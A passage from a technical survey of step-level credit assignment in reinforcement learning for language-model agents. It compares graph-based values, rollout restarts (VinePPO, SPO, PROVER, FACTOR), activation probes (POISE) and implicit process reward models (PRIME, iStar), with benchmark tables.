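Feng, Han and colleagues tested an alternative in which each state's potential is the discounted average of its successors' potentials, instead of depending on the best one. The shortest-path method did better, by 15.9 points on Sokoban and about three points on ALFWorld. But the average weights every successor equally, so an action that seven agents took counts no more than an action that one agent took. It therefore doesn't estimate the value of the current policy, and the experiment provides little evidence about methods that do.

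Two later methods average in a way that reflects the policy's behaviour. In *Group-Graph Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues average the discounted outcomes of all the visits to a state, then credit actions with the change in this average. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, pass values backward through the graph and weight each action by how often agents took it:

V(s) = Σₐ π̂(a|s) Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) γV(s′)

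Here π̂ is the share of visits to s in which the agent chose a, and P̂ is the share of those choices that led to s′. The trainer repeats the calculation for every state until the values stop changing.

The two-attempt example shows that these methods are not interchangeable. The table applies each rule to it with γ = 0.9.

| State | Shortest path (RewardFlow) | Average outcome (Wang and colleagues) | Weighted values (Yao and colleagues) |
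|---|---|---|---|
| A, first page of results | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| B, second page of results | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| C, page for the shirt | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Better action from A | a, open the shirt | c, next page | a, open the shirt |

Averaging outcomes gives the second page of results a high value because the only agent that visited it happened to succeed. This value doesn't reflect that the agent then went through page C, where another agent failed. Yao and colleagues' rule accounts for this by passing values through the graph. Like RewardFlow, it favours opening the shirt directly, but it doesn't assume the best outcome from every state. The improvement over GiGPO in this example therefore comes from joining the paths and doesn't require that assumption.

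Experiments have not yet shown which rule trains better agents. Wang and colleagues report 95.0% on ALFWorld and 71.2% on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, well above RewardFlow's scores. But the GiGPO scores they compare with are the same as the published ones, which the RewardFlow team could not reproduce, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the two papers comes from the rule for assigning credit. Wang and colleagues' calculation is also fast, taking about one second per iteration.

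### What the graph needs to work

The backward search has to start from a successful end, so if every attempt at a task fails, all potentials are zero and RewardFlow gives no step-level credit. GRPO's score is also zero then. The 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 4.1% of ALFWorld attempts before training. If all tasks were equally hard, about 72% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success at first, and the share would be higher if the successes were concentrated on a few easy tasks. RewardFlow makes better use of the first successes but does not help an agent find them. If all eight attempts succeed, GRPO's score is again zero, but the potentials still differ, so RewardFlow can teach the agent to take a shorter route.

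RewardFlow also depends on the score for the whole attempt. Feng, Han and colleagues varied the weights of the two scores for the 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld.

| Weight of step-level score | Weight of whole-attempt score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 59.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 75.5% |

Adding the step-level score to the whole-attempt score raised the success rate by 16 points, but training on the step-level score alone gave 7.0%, lower than the untrained model's 13.5%. GACA, a variant of GiGPO, reached 84.6% on ALFWorld with its step-level score alone, though with a different model and set-up. The failure may therefore be specific to distance-based credit, which ignores how the agent's own attempt ended. Whatever the cause, these distances are useful only as a supplement to the outcome reward.

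Someone also has to define what counts as the same state. ALFWorld describes an agent as carrying an apple whether or not the agent has washed it, so RewardFlow includes code that adds "[cleaned]" to the description. Without this kind of correction, the graph would merge the states before and after an essential step. The success rate fell from 75.5% to 53.9% without state preparation, and to 60.2% without the filter for invalid actions. The 53.9% is below the 59.4% achieved with the whole-attempt score alone, which suggests that a graph built on poor state definitions can be worse than no graph.

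Writing such rules for each new environment takes effort, so the researchers tested whether a language model could do it. GPT-5.6 wrote a program to standardize ALFWorld states without seeing the handwritten rules. On 128 stored attempts, the rewards from its program and the handwritten one matched in sign (positive, negative or zero) for 96.9% of actions. Most of these rewards are zero, which makes matches easy to get. Among actions to which at least one program gave a nonzero reward, the two gave the same reward in 77.7% of cases, compared with 34.1% without standardizing the states. The result is promising, but the researchers only compared rewards in this test and did not train an agent with them.

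States are even harder to define when the agent's work is mostly free text. Feng, Han and colleagues tried RewardFlow on mathematics problems that a model solves by alternating written reasoning with Python code. In one version, two states matched only if their full histories were identical, and the trainer created shared states by branching new attempts off existing ones. In the other version, a 14-billion-parameter model rewrote the states in a standard form. The table gives the average accuracy over eight answers per problem. The baseline is GRPO with the same branching.

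| Problems | GRPO with branching | RewardFlow, identical histories | RewardFlow, states rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 62.3% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the differences there amount to a few correct answers. On the larger MATH-500 set, one version of RewardFlow is half a point above the baseline and the other is 2.5 points below it. The graph's benefits on household tasks and box puzzles do not appear to carry over to math problems, where a model can express the same progress in many ways and two attempts rarely pass through a state that a program can recognize as shared.

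## Restarting from intermediate states to measure their value

GiGPO and RewardFlow can compare actions only at states that several attempts reach. A trainer that can return to any state can instead restart the policy there, let it finish the task several times, and use the average reward to estimate V(s). Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM run the same kind of rollouts to label data for a PRM. Since 2024, researchers have also used the average directly in the policy update, so there is no PRM to train or keep current. This works well for text, but for agents it depends on how quickly and exactly the environment can return to an earlier state.

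### VinePPO: rollouts in place of a critic

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's critic with rollouts. They trained on mathematics problems, and each iteration goes through these steps:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to each of 64 problems.
2. The trainer splits every solution into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation.
3. At the start of each step, the trainer feeds the problem and the solution so far back to the current policy, which writes K = 9 separate endings.
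4. The share of endings with the right answer is the value estimate, V̂(s).
5. Every token in a step gets the change in value across that step as its advantage.
6. The trainer applies PPO's usual clipped update to the original solutions. It does not train on the endings.

In one example, the policy has to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. Its second step starts calculating f(4) instead of solving f(x) = 4. That step gets −0.6, and the later steps get zero because the solution is already lost. In another example, one step gets −0.3 and the next +0.4, although neither contains a mistake or an insight. A single estimate that was too low could cause both scores, because the value of the state between two steps is used to score both steps.

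To measure accuracy, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 rollouts from each state, treated the average as the true value, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05. With DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic's accuracy rose gradually to 65%, while VinePPO's stayed between 70% and 90%. For most of training, the critic was also close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. It seemed well trained by a standard measure of fit, so too little training was probably not the problem. The critic's errors grew later in the solutions, where the text varies more, while VinePPO's estimates became more accurate as the outcome became more certain.

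An estimate from nine rollouts would fall within 0.05 of a true value of 0.7 only 27% of the time, so VinePPO's high accuracy implies that most states were close to certain success or certain failure. VinePPO's errors are random and average out over many updates, whereas a critic can make the same error repeatedly.

### Slower iterations, but fewer of them

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO with both models and on both problem sets tested. The table shows how quickly it matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH.

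| Model | PPO, time per iteration | VinePPO, time per iteration | Reduction in iterations | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent with each other. For the smaller model, a ninefold reduction in iterations at these average times would make VinePPO 1.9 times faster, not 3.0, so the size of that speed-up is uncertain, though VinePPO is faster by either calculation.

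MATH solutions have about eight steps on average, so 512 solutions need roughly 37,000 endings per iteration. Inference software can generate many of these at once, at up to 30,000 tokens per second on the eight GPUs used for the larger model, which is why the time per iteration less than doubled. VinePPO also saves the 112 GB of GPU memory that a critic as large as that model needs during training. In tests with the smaller model, increasing K from 1 to 3 to 9 raised accuracy and shortened the total training time.

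### Choosing where to restart

Many of these endings provide little information, because most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures values at fewer points. Its first method, SPO-chain, finds tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9, where the solution could most easily have gone another way. It cuts the solution after every five such tokens and runs nine rollouts from each cut. The change in value across a segment becomes the advantage of its low-probability tokens, and the trainer ignores the other tokens.

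With RhoMath on GSM8K, SPO-chain was more accurate than VinePPO and spent less time generating text. With DeepSeekMath on MATH, it performed about as well as VinePPO with far fewer restarts. But much of its lead over GRPO comes from ignoring high-probability tokens, which requires no rollouts.

| GSM8K accuracy | Update all tokens | Update uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
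| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The rollouts add 9.3 points when the trainer updates all tokens, but only 3.1 when it updates just the uncertain ones. A developer should probably try updating only the uncertain tokens first, because that requires no extra rollouts.

Guo and colleagues considered VinePPO impractical for long reasoning, so they designed a second method, SPO-tree, which also trains the policy on the rollouts used to estimate values. The policy writes six openings of 600 tokens, six continuations of each opening, and six endings for each continuation, giving 216 answers per problem. An opening's value is the average result of its 36 answers, and a continuation's value is the average result of its six. Each segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of the segments that share its starting point.

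On 500 MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with SPO-tree scored 73.6% when its solutions were limited to about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% when trained with GRPO. At 4,000 tokens the scores were 82.8% and 75.2%, and at 32,000 they were 84.8% and 84.0%. Before this training, the model already scored 83.8% at the longest limit, so the main benefit was that it learned to reach its answers in fewer tokens.

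### What an agent's environment has to restore

Restarting a text means feeding in its prefix again, which takes little compute but is not exact. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, found that recomputing a prefix gives slightly different internal numbers from those in the original run. In tests of single uncertain tokens, these differences changed whether the estimated credit was positive, negative or zero in 34% of cases, compared with 15% when Matteson repeated the measurement. The errors averaged about zero, so they matter little for training that combines many estimates.

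Restarting an agent from an intermediate state also requires restoring its environment, because feeding in the conversation does not restore the contents of a shopping basket or the files the agent has changed. Zhang adds that calls to outside services can fail and that an agent's history may omit hidden server data. A usable snapshot has to include everything that affects what happens next. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing such snapshots, therefore records local and remote state together.

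New software is reducing the time and memory needed to restart from intermediate states. *DeltaBox* (2026) can return a sandbox to an earlier state in milliseconds if a copy of that state is still in memory. *BunshinRL* (2026) uses about 0.5 GB of memory for each copy of an agent's whole workspace, half as much as the established tool CRIU.

Snapshots also let a trainer create the shared states that GiGPO finds by chance. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs one complete attempt, returns to the steps where the policy was least certain, and tries other actions there. Each action's advantage is its return minus the average return of the alternatives. With the same number of rollouts, the method beat GRPO by 3.6 to 6.1 points on tasks that included WebShop, ALFWorld and software repair.

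He and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average at the branching steps. They also pass some of this credit back to earlier steps, but the credit passed back should average zero however good those steps were, because it only measures whether a later action did better than its alternatives. The agent therefore learns mainly about the branching steps.

### PROVER: testing one decisive segment

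Jung and colleagues use a language model to decide where to spend the restarts. Their method, PROVER, appears in Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, and works as follows:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task. PROVER continues only if one, two or three of them succeed.
2. A judge, GPT-5.4 mini, reads the shortest successful attempt and can search the failed ones for a common mistake. It picks up to four consecutive turns that solved or avoided the problem.
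3. The trainer restores the states just before and just after those turns, and runs the current policy eight times from each.
4. The difference between the two success rates is the estimated advantage of the segment. If it is positive, the trainer adds it to the GRPO score of those turns. Otherwise, the GRPO score stays as it is.

In the T-shirt example, the judge might pick the turn in which the agent selects medium as the one to test. The rollouts would then determine the size of that turn's bonus, about 0.2.

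Jung and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models. The column "GRPO, more attempts" shows results for GRPO with as many rollouts as PROVER used. SPO-chain is a simplified version that cuts successful attempts into three roughly equal parts.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GRPO, more attempts | GiGPO | SPO-chain | PROVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 2 billion parameters | 84.1% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 75.9% | 90.8% |
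| ALFWorld, 4 billion | 93.8% | 93.3% | 97.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| WebShop, 2 billion | 42.5% | 39.0% | 44.6% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| WebShop, 4 billion | 45.7% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 47.5% | 47.9% |
| Search questions, 2 billion | 35.6% | 37.8% | 36.2% | 27.7% | 39.8% |
| Search questions, 4 billion | 40.9% | 41.2% | 41.8% | 39.9% | 47.0% |

PROVER beat GRPO in all six rows, by an average of 5.4 points with the smaller model and 4.3 with the larger one. Extra attempts did not help GRPO much, so the gain comes from how PROVER uses its rollouts. Like RewardFlow's error bars, these scores do not account for variation between training runs, so PROVER's small leads on WebShop, and on ALFWorld with the larger model, may be due to chance.

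The choice of segment seems essential. With random segments, the larger model averaged 59.7% over the three tasks, no better than GRPO's 60.1% and well below PROVER's 64.4%. On search questions, 19.5% of random segments had a positive estimate, compared with 62.5% of those the judge chose. The judge does not need to be especially capable, since using an open 9-billion-parameter model as the judge gave an average of 62.8%, about the same as using the full GPT-5.4 (62.4%).

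Keeping only positive estimates introduces a bias, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a segment leaves the chance of success unchanged at 50%. With eight rollouts from the state before it and eight from the state after, it would still get a positive estimate 40% of the time, and its average bonus would be about 0.1. This is small compared with the GRPO score of a successful attempt, which is 0.75 in their version if two of eight attempts succeed. PROVER also gives no extra penalty for the mistakes in failed attempts, so it addresses only part of the credit assignment problem.

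### When restarts are affordable

With the larger model, PROVER generated 2.4% more text than GRPO on ALFWorld and 16.8% more on search questions. Training iterations took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on search questions. The overhead on ALFWorld is low partly because the larger model usually succeeds, so few groups qualify for a test. GRPO needed eight or nine attempts per task to match PROVER's rollouts on ALFWorld with the larger model, and 11 or 12 with the smaller one.

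Where to restart matters more in longer tasks. For a group of eight 50-step attempts, running nine rollouts after every step, as in VinePPO, would take about 88,000 environment steps. If PROVER tests a segment near the middle, its 16 rollouts take about 400 steps, as many as the eight original attempts combined.

In a near-instant text simulation, even 88,000 steps may be acceptable. If each step takes five seconds, though, 88,000 steps need about five days of machine time for a single task, while 400 need 33 minutes. Running PROVER's 16 rollouts in parallel would cut the wait to about two minutes and take roughly 8 GB of extra memory at BunshinRL's rate. Restarts therefore suit fast environments that a trainer can copy or reset. They remove the need to train a critic or PRM, but on a live website that the trainer cannot restore, it has to estimate a state's value another way.

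## POISE and related probes: predicting value from a model's activations

A language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for every token it reads or writes. These activations carry some information about how likely the model is to succeed, and a small regression, called a probe, can extract it without restarts or a second language model. Probes predict the average reward on a whole task well, but it is much less clear that they can measure how the chance of success changes from one step to the next.

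### How POISE predicts a reward

In May 2026, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, introduced POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation) for training on problems with automatically checked answers. With the open model Qwen3-4B, each update goes through these steps:

1. The policy writes two independent responses to each of 256 problems, and a program gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
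2. The trainer passes the responses through the policy to compute token probabilities, which the update needs anyway. During this pass, it copies the activations from layer 19, about halfway through the network.
3. It averages the activations over the last ten tokens of the prompt, and separately over the last ten tokens of the reasoning. It then adds three entropies, which measure how uncertain the policy was about its next token, averaged over the whole response, the reasoning and the final answer. This gives 5,123 numbers per response.
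4. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, turns these numbers into a predicted reward between 0 and 1.
5. Each response's advantage is its own reward minus the prediction made from the other response. Every token in the response gets this advantage in the usual clipped update.
6. The trainer refits the regression on the new responses and a buffer of recent ones.

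The buffer holds 4,096 examples, or eight updates' worth, so the probe follows the policy as it changes. For the first 16 updates, while the buffer fills, the baseline is the other response's reward. When training mixes subjects, there are separate regressions for mathematics, code and everything else.

The regression takes one response as input and learns to predict the other response's reward. Both responses have the same chance of success, so the average target is the value of the prompt. The agent succeeds at the T-shirt task 40% of the time, so the best prediction is 0.4 whether the input response is right or wrong.

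### Why the baseline comes from the other response

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the baseline does not depend on the action. A prediction made from a response breaks this rule if the trainer uses it for the same response. Suppose the policy writes two correct answers, one confident and one hesitant, and the probe predicts 0.9 and 0.3. Their advantages would be 0.1 and 0.7, so training would favour hesitation. If b(y) is the prediction from response y, and the probe stays fixed during the update, the average update is

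E[(R − b(y)) ∇ log π(y|x)] = ∇E[R] − ∇E[b(y)]

The second term pushes the policy toward responses for which the probe predicts failure.

With two responses, y₁ and y₂, the trainer can use b(y₂) as the baseline for y₁. The responses are independent given the prompt x, so the average splits into two factors:

E[b(y₂) ∇ log π(y₁|x)] = E[b(y₂)] · E[∇ log π(y₁|x)]

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1. An inaccurate probe therefore makes training noisier but does not bias it. The trainer computes all the baselines before refitting the regression, so a response's own reward cannot affect its baseline. On seven mathematics benchmarks, POISE raised average accuracy from 25.8% to 50.1%. When each response supplied its own baseline, the average reached 40.7%.

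RLOO, an older method, also avoids the bias by using the other response's actual reward as the baseline, but a single reward is a noisy estimate. If the policy succeeds 40% of the time, the variance of the advantage is 0.48 with RLOO and 0.24 with an exact baseline. GRPO reduces this noise by averaging over more responses to the same problem, which leaves room for fewer problems in each update. Choi and colleagues show that for B responses in total, m per problem and a fixed baseline, the covariance of the update is

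(Σ_w + m·Σ_b) / B

Here Σ_w measures how much updates vary between responses to the same problem, and Σ_b measures how much the average update varies between problems. The second term grows with m, so it would be ideal to use one response per problem and get a good baseline from another source. POISE uses two responses because the second makes the baseline more accurate. A version with one response per problem and a probe that read only the prompt reached 47.5% on the mathematics benchmarks.

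### Accuracy compared with a trained critic

Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a critic that started as a copy of the policy. They trained both on the same 4,096 examples and checked their predictions against the average reward of eight new responses per prompt. The table averages their results over five datasets covering mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions.

| Policy | Critic, correlation | Probe, correlation | Critic, mean error | Probe, mean error |
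|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset and the smaller error in 16. For GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in the critic because memory was limited.

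The comparison favours the probe because a few thousand examples are not many for training a whole network like the critic, and because the critic read only the prompt, while the probe also used activations from a response. On one mathematics dataset with Qwen3-4B, the critic's correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.57 for a probe limited to the prompt's activations and 0.82 for one limited to the reasoning's activations. The probe's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the response.

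### Training results

For the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained two models on 92,000 problems from six subjects. POISE, RLOO and DAPO had the same computing budget of two days on four GPUs for Qwen3-4B and six days for OLMo-3-7B. DAPO, the variant of GRPO that skips groups with uniform outcomes, used eight responses per problem. PPO used one response per problem, and its critic, which was as large as the policy, predicted a value at every token. Each method used the same number of responses per update.

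| Average over 17 benchmarks | Before training | RLOO | DAPO | PPO with critic | POISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.2 | 56.4 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.8 | 48.3 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

POISE led DAPO by 1.4 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.0 points with OLMo-3-7B. With Qwen3-4B, about three quarters of the lead comes from two benchmarks, one on writing code and one on predicting its output. With OLMo-3-7B, the lead is spread widely, with POISE ahead on 15 of 17 benchmarks. POISE also led RLOO by about 1.6 points with each model, which is the best measure of the probe's contribution because the two methods differ only in the baseline.

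PPO and POISE scored too closely to tell which is better. POISE's lead of 0.9 points with Qwen3-4B comes entirely from two logic benchmarks, and PPO was slightly ahead on average over the other 15. POISE's main advantage over PPO is therefore that it does not have to store and train a second large network.

POISE predicts the value of a prompt, so it replaces the baseline that a critic or a group of attempts would provide. Every step of an attempt still gets the same credit, so these results do not show that a probe can credit steps. Choi and colleagues leave tracking value across an agent's turns to future work.

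### Can a probe follow an agent's progress?

To credit steps, a probe would have to predict V(s) at every state. It could read the activations just before the agent writes its next action, so the prediction would not depend on that action and would not require a second attempt. The credit for a step would then be the change in the prediction from before the step to after it. This is a harder test than POISE's, because the part of the prediction that reflects the task's difficulty is the same both times and cancels out.

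Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained linear probes to predict from an agent's first few turns whether it would eventually fail. By stopping the attempts that seemed most likely to fail, they saved up to 60% of generated tokens on TextCraft and 55% on WebShop, while aiming to let 90% of the eventually successful attempts finish. But a probe can predict failure partly by recognizing difficult tasks.

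Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. They measured the chance that a predictor gives a failed attempt a higher risk score than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On one set of software tasks, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate for a given model scored 0.945 when they compared attempts across all tasks and models. It scored 0.5 when they compared attempts by the same model at the same task, because it gave all of those attempts the same risk score.

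They then tested linear probes on two coding agents with ten attempts at each task, reading the activations after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. Within a task, the probes averaged 0.509 for one agent and 0.513 for the other. For the second agent, the data rule out a score above about 0.55, but not a weak signal.

A probe for a baseline like POISE's should recognize difficult tasks, but a score near 0.5 is a serious problem for crediting steps. The score does not prove that the activations lack information about value, because even exact values would hardly separate the attempts if early turns barely affect the outcome. Predictions from observable behaviour improved later in the attempts, so probes might also do better there.

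### Values of intermediate states in robotics

Results from robot policies are more encouraging. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The researchers froze the models' weights and fitted linear probes to activations from 1,400 simulated attempts. The probes' target value was 0 throughout a failed attempt and rose toward 1 as a successful attempt neared its end.

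For the policy Pi0.5, a probe explained 74% of the variation in this target on new attempts at familiar tasks and 55% on new tasks. It also correctly ranked about 92% of pairs of states from the same task and time step, so it was not just recognizing easy tasks or counting steps. These pairs were easier to tell apart than the coding attempts because they could come from late in an attempt, the researchers excluded pairs with similar targets, and an image can show directly whether the robot has moved the right object.

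Much of the information may come from the image rather than anything the policy has learned about success. DINOv2, a general image model with no robot training, reached 69% and 51%, and even a baseline of random projections (randomly weighted sums of its inputs) reached 56% and 39%.

The researchers also used the probe to choose between movements. At each decision, Pi0.5 proposed 16 sequences of movements, a simulator carried out the first five movements of each, and the probe scored the resulting states. On a plate-pushing task, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. Selection also depended on the simulator's rewards and on whether any sequence had already completed the task, so the probe accounts for only part of this gain.

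*V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) added a value estimate to an existing tree search, which isolated the estimate's benefit more cleanly. Its value head, a three-layer network with 2.4 million parameters, takes the final activations of the frozen robot policy Octo and predicts the discounted final reward. The search then favors movements that lead to states with high predicted reward.

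With 600 seconds of search per attempt, the success rate was 87.4% with or without the value head. With 1,800 seconds, it was 91.6% with the head and 88.4% without it, a difference of 16 attempts out of 500, which could be chance. Near the start of a search, the head gave similar low values to many options, so it could help only once the search reached states closer to success. This would also be a problem for credit assignment, because credit for the early steps of a long task is the hardest to determine by other means.

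### Small value heads in agent training

Activations that are good enough to describe a state may still say little about an action. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, ran into this problem with agents that operate Android phones. Digi-Q predicts Q(s,a) from a screenshot and a proposed action, using a small network on top of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model separate from the policy. Training has three stages:

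1. The researchers fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 to predict whether an action will noticeably change the screen. They get the labels by comparing the screenshots before and after each action, so nobody has to label anything by hand.
2. They freeze LLaVA-1.5 and train the small network, about 1% of the parameters, on stored attempts. Its target for an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next screen.
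3. For each stored screen, a policy that imitates the stored attempts proposes 16 actions. The agent learns to imitate the one with the highest Q, provided that its predicted advantage is positive.

On web-shopping tasks, the policy that collected the data succeeded 25.0% of the time. Digi-Q raised this to 58.0%, compared with 47.6% for DigiRL, the best earlier method that learned from stored attempts. Without the initial fine-tuning stage, success reached only 31.9%. The off-the-shelf activations did not represent actions well, so the predictions did not distinguish finely between actions on the same screen, such as clicks in different places. The small network takes little compute to train, but it depends on first fine-tuning a whole vision-language model.

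The most direct evidence that a small value head can credit a language agent's steps comes from FACTOR, the method in *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026). FACTOR restores two intermediate states, runs the policy four times from each, and trains the head on the outcomes. The head then predicts values for the other states, and each action's credit is the change in predicted value. The value at the start is the baseline for the whole attempt, so the credits add up to the attempt's overall advantage.

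With a 7-billion-parameter model, FACTOR beat SERL, the method it builds on, by 2.2 points on ALFWorld, 2.4 on WebShop and 4.2 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. It was ahead in all three training runs in each environment. SERL gives every action the score of the whole attempt and adjusts the weights of individual tokens. When Ma and colleagues removed only FACTOR's credit for individual actions, success fell by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points, so most of the gain comes from that credit.

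The head let FACTOR run rollouts from two states instead of every state, but training still took 3.5 times as many environment interactions as SERL and 1.25 times as long. FACTOR also requires an environment that the trainer can restore, so it does not solve the problem of training on live websites.

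## iStar and progress advantage: scoring steps by comparing two policies

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that tend to earn more reward than the alternatives, so a higher probability under the trained policy than under the reference policy is evidence that an action is good. The action's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. Once both models exist, scoring an attempt takes one pass through each and requires no step labels, rollouts from intermediate states or recurring states.

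iStar trains a second model to produce this ratio and uses the scores to train an agent. Progress advantage trains nothing and compares two existing checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. iStar has clear gains in agent training behind it, although it has to update a second large model. Progress advantage is cheaper, but its tests only cover scoring finished attempts, and its best results depend on choices made after seeing the data.

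### From rewards to a ratio of probabilities

Many training methods maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In a single state, if the action values are known, the best policy maximizes

Σₐ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

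π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β) over all actions. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s,a) − β log Z(s)

Substituting this into the first formula shows that the highest achievable value in the state, V(s), is β log Z(s). The right-hand side is therefore the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). Both Q and V include the penalties as well as the rewards.

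In the T-shirt example, the reference policy selects medium 75% of the time and large 25%, and their action values are 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. With β = 0.5, the best policy selects medium 94% of the time and large 6%. The scores are 0.5 × log(0.94/0.75) = +0.11 for medium and 0.5 × log(0.06/0.25) = −0.69 for large. They differ by 0.8, as do the action values. Unlike ordinary advantages, the scores do not average to zero under the trained policy, because V(s) includes the penalty, but they rank the actions in a state correctly.

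A step usually contains many tokens. The probability of the step is the product of its token probabilities, so its score is the sum of the token scores.

### Implicit PRMs in mathematics

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, used this ratio to get a PRM from outcome labels alone. They trained a language model π_θ so that the score of a whole solution y,

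r(y) = β log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)),

predicts whether the final answer is right. One version passes r(y) through a function that turns it into a probability of success. Another version learns from pairs by giving the right solution a higher score than the wrong one. After training, the score of any step is the part of r(y) that comes from its tokens. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM because nobody trained it on steps.

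They prove that the running total after step t equals

β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where the average is over all the ways the reference policy could finish the solution. This total lies between the average final score and the best one, much as if it were between Math-Shepherd's soft and hard labels. But the formula holds for any pair of language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the score of the whole solution, not that either is accurate.

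An implicit PRM saves compute by skipping the rollouts, since it needs only a check of the final answer. Yuan and colleagues generated eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and trained PRMs on them in several ways. Counting both data collection and training, their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd used 38.8 times as much compute as the implicit PRM that predicts success directly.

The PRMs were tested by using each to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three models. Average accuracy was 48.4% for that implicit PRM, 50.4% for the one trained on pairs, and 47.8% for Math-Shepherd. The gain in accuracy is small, so the main benefit is the saving in compute. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not help. Scoring also requires running the reference model, which raised the total compute for generating and scoring solutions by 10–50%.

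Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, brought implicit PRMs into reinforcement learning with a method called PRIME. It updates the PRM on the policy's latest solutions and their outcome labels, so the PRM stays current as the policy changes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME combines token scores with outcome rewards, using the other solutions to the same problem as a baseline.

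PRIME improved a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 15.1% on reasoning benchmarks. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) later tested PRIME on six benchmarks, where it raised the average from 23.3 to 36.0. Both figures compare PRIME with the model before reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much the token scores added to ordinary outcome rewards. The later paper also notes that PRIME's credit depends on how well the PRM learns during training. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) adds that token-level scores often generalize poorly and are noisy, because the PRM must divide one outcome among many tokens.

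### How iStar trains an agent

iStar, first published in September 2025, scores whole steps instead of tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, describe a training loop with two models, the policy and an implicit PRM that normally starts as a copy of it. Each iteration goes through these steps:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at each task, and a program or a judge scores the outcomes.
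2. The PRM gives each action the score r(aₜ) = β log(π_PRM(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)), where π_old is the policy that made the attempts and β = 0.05.
3. The trainer pairs successful attempts with failed ones and updates the PRM to give the successful attempt in each pair a higher total score.
4. It subtracts the mean of all the step scores in the group of eight attempts and divides by their standard deviation.
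5. It adds the result to the usual score for the whole attempt and updates the policy with clipping.

The third step uses a loss called direct preference optimization (DPO):

−log σ(Σₜ r(aₜ⁺) − Σₜ r(aₜ⁻))

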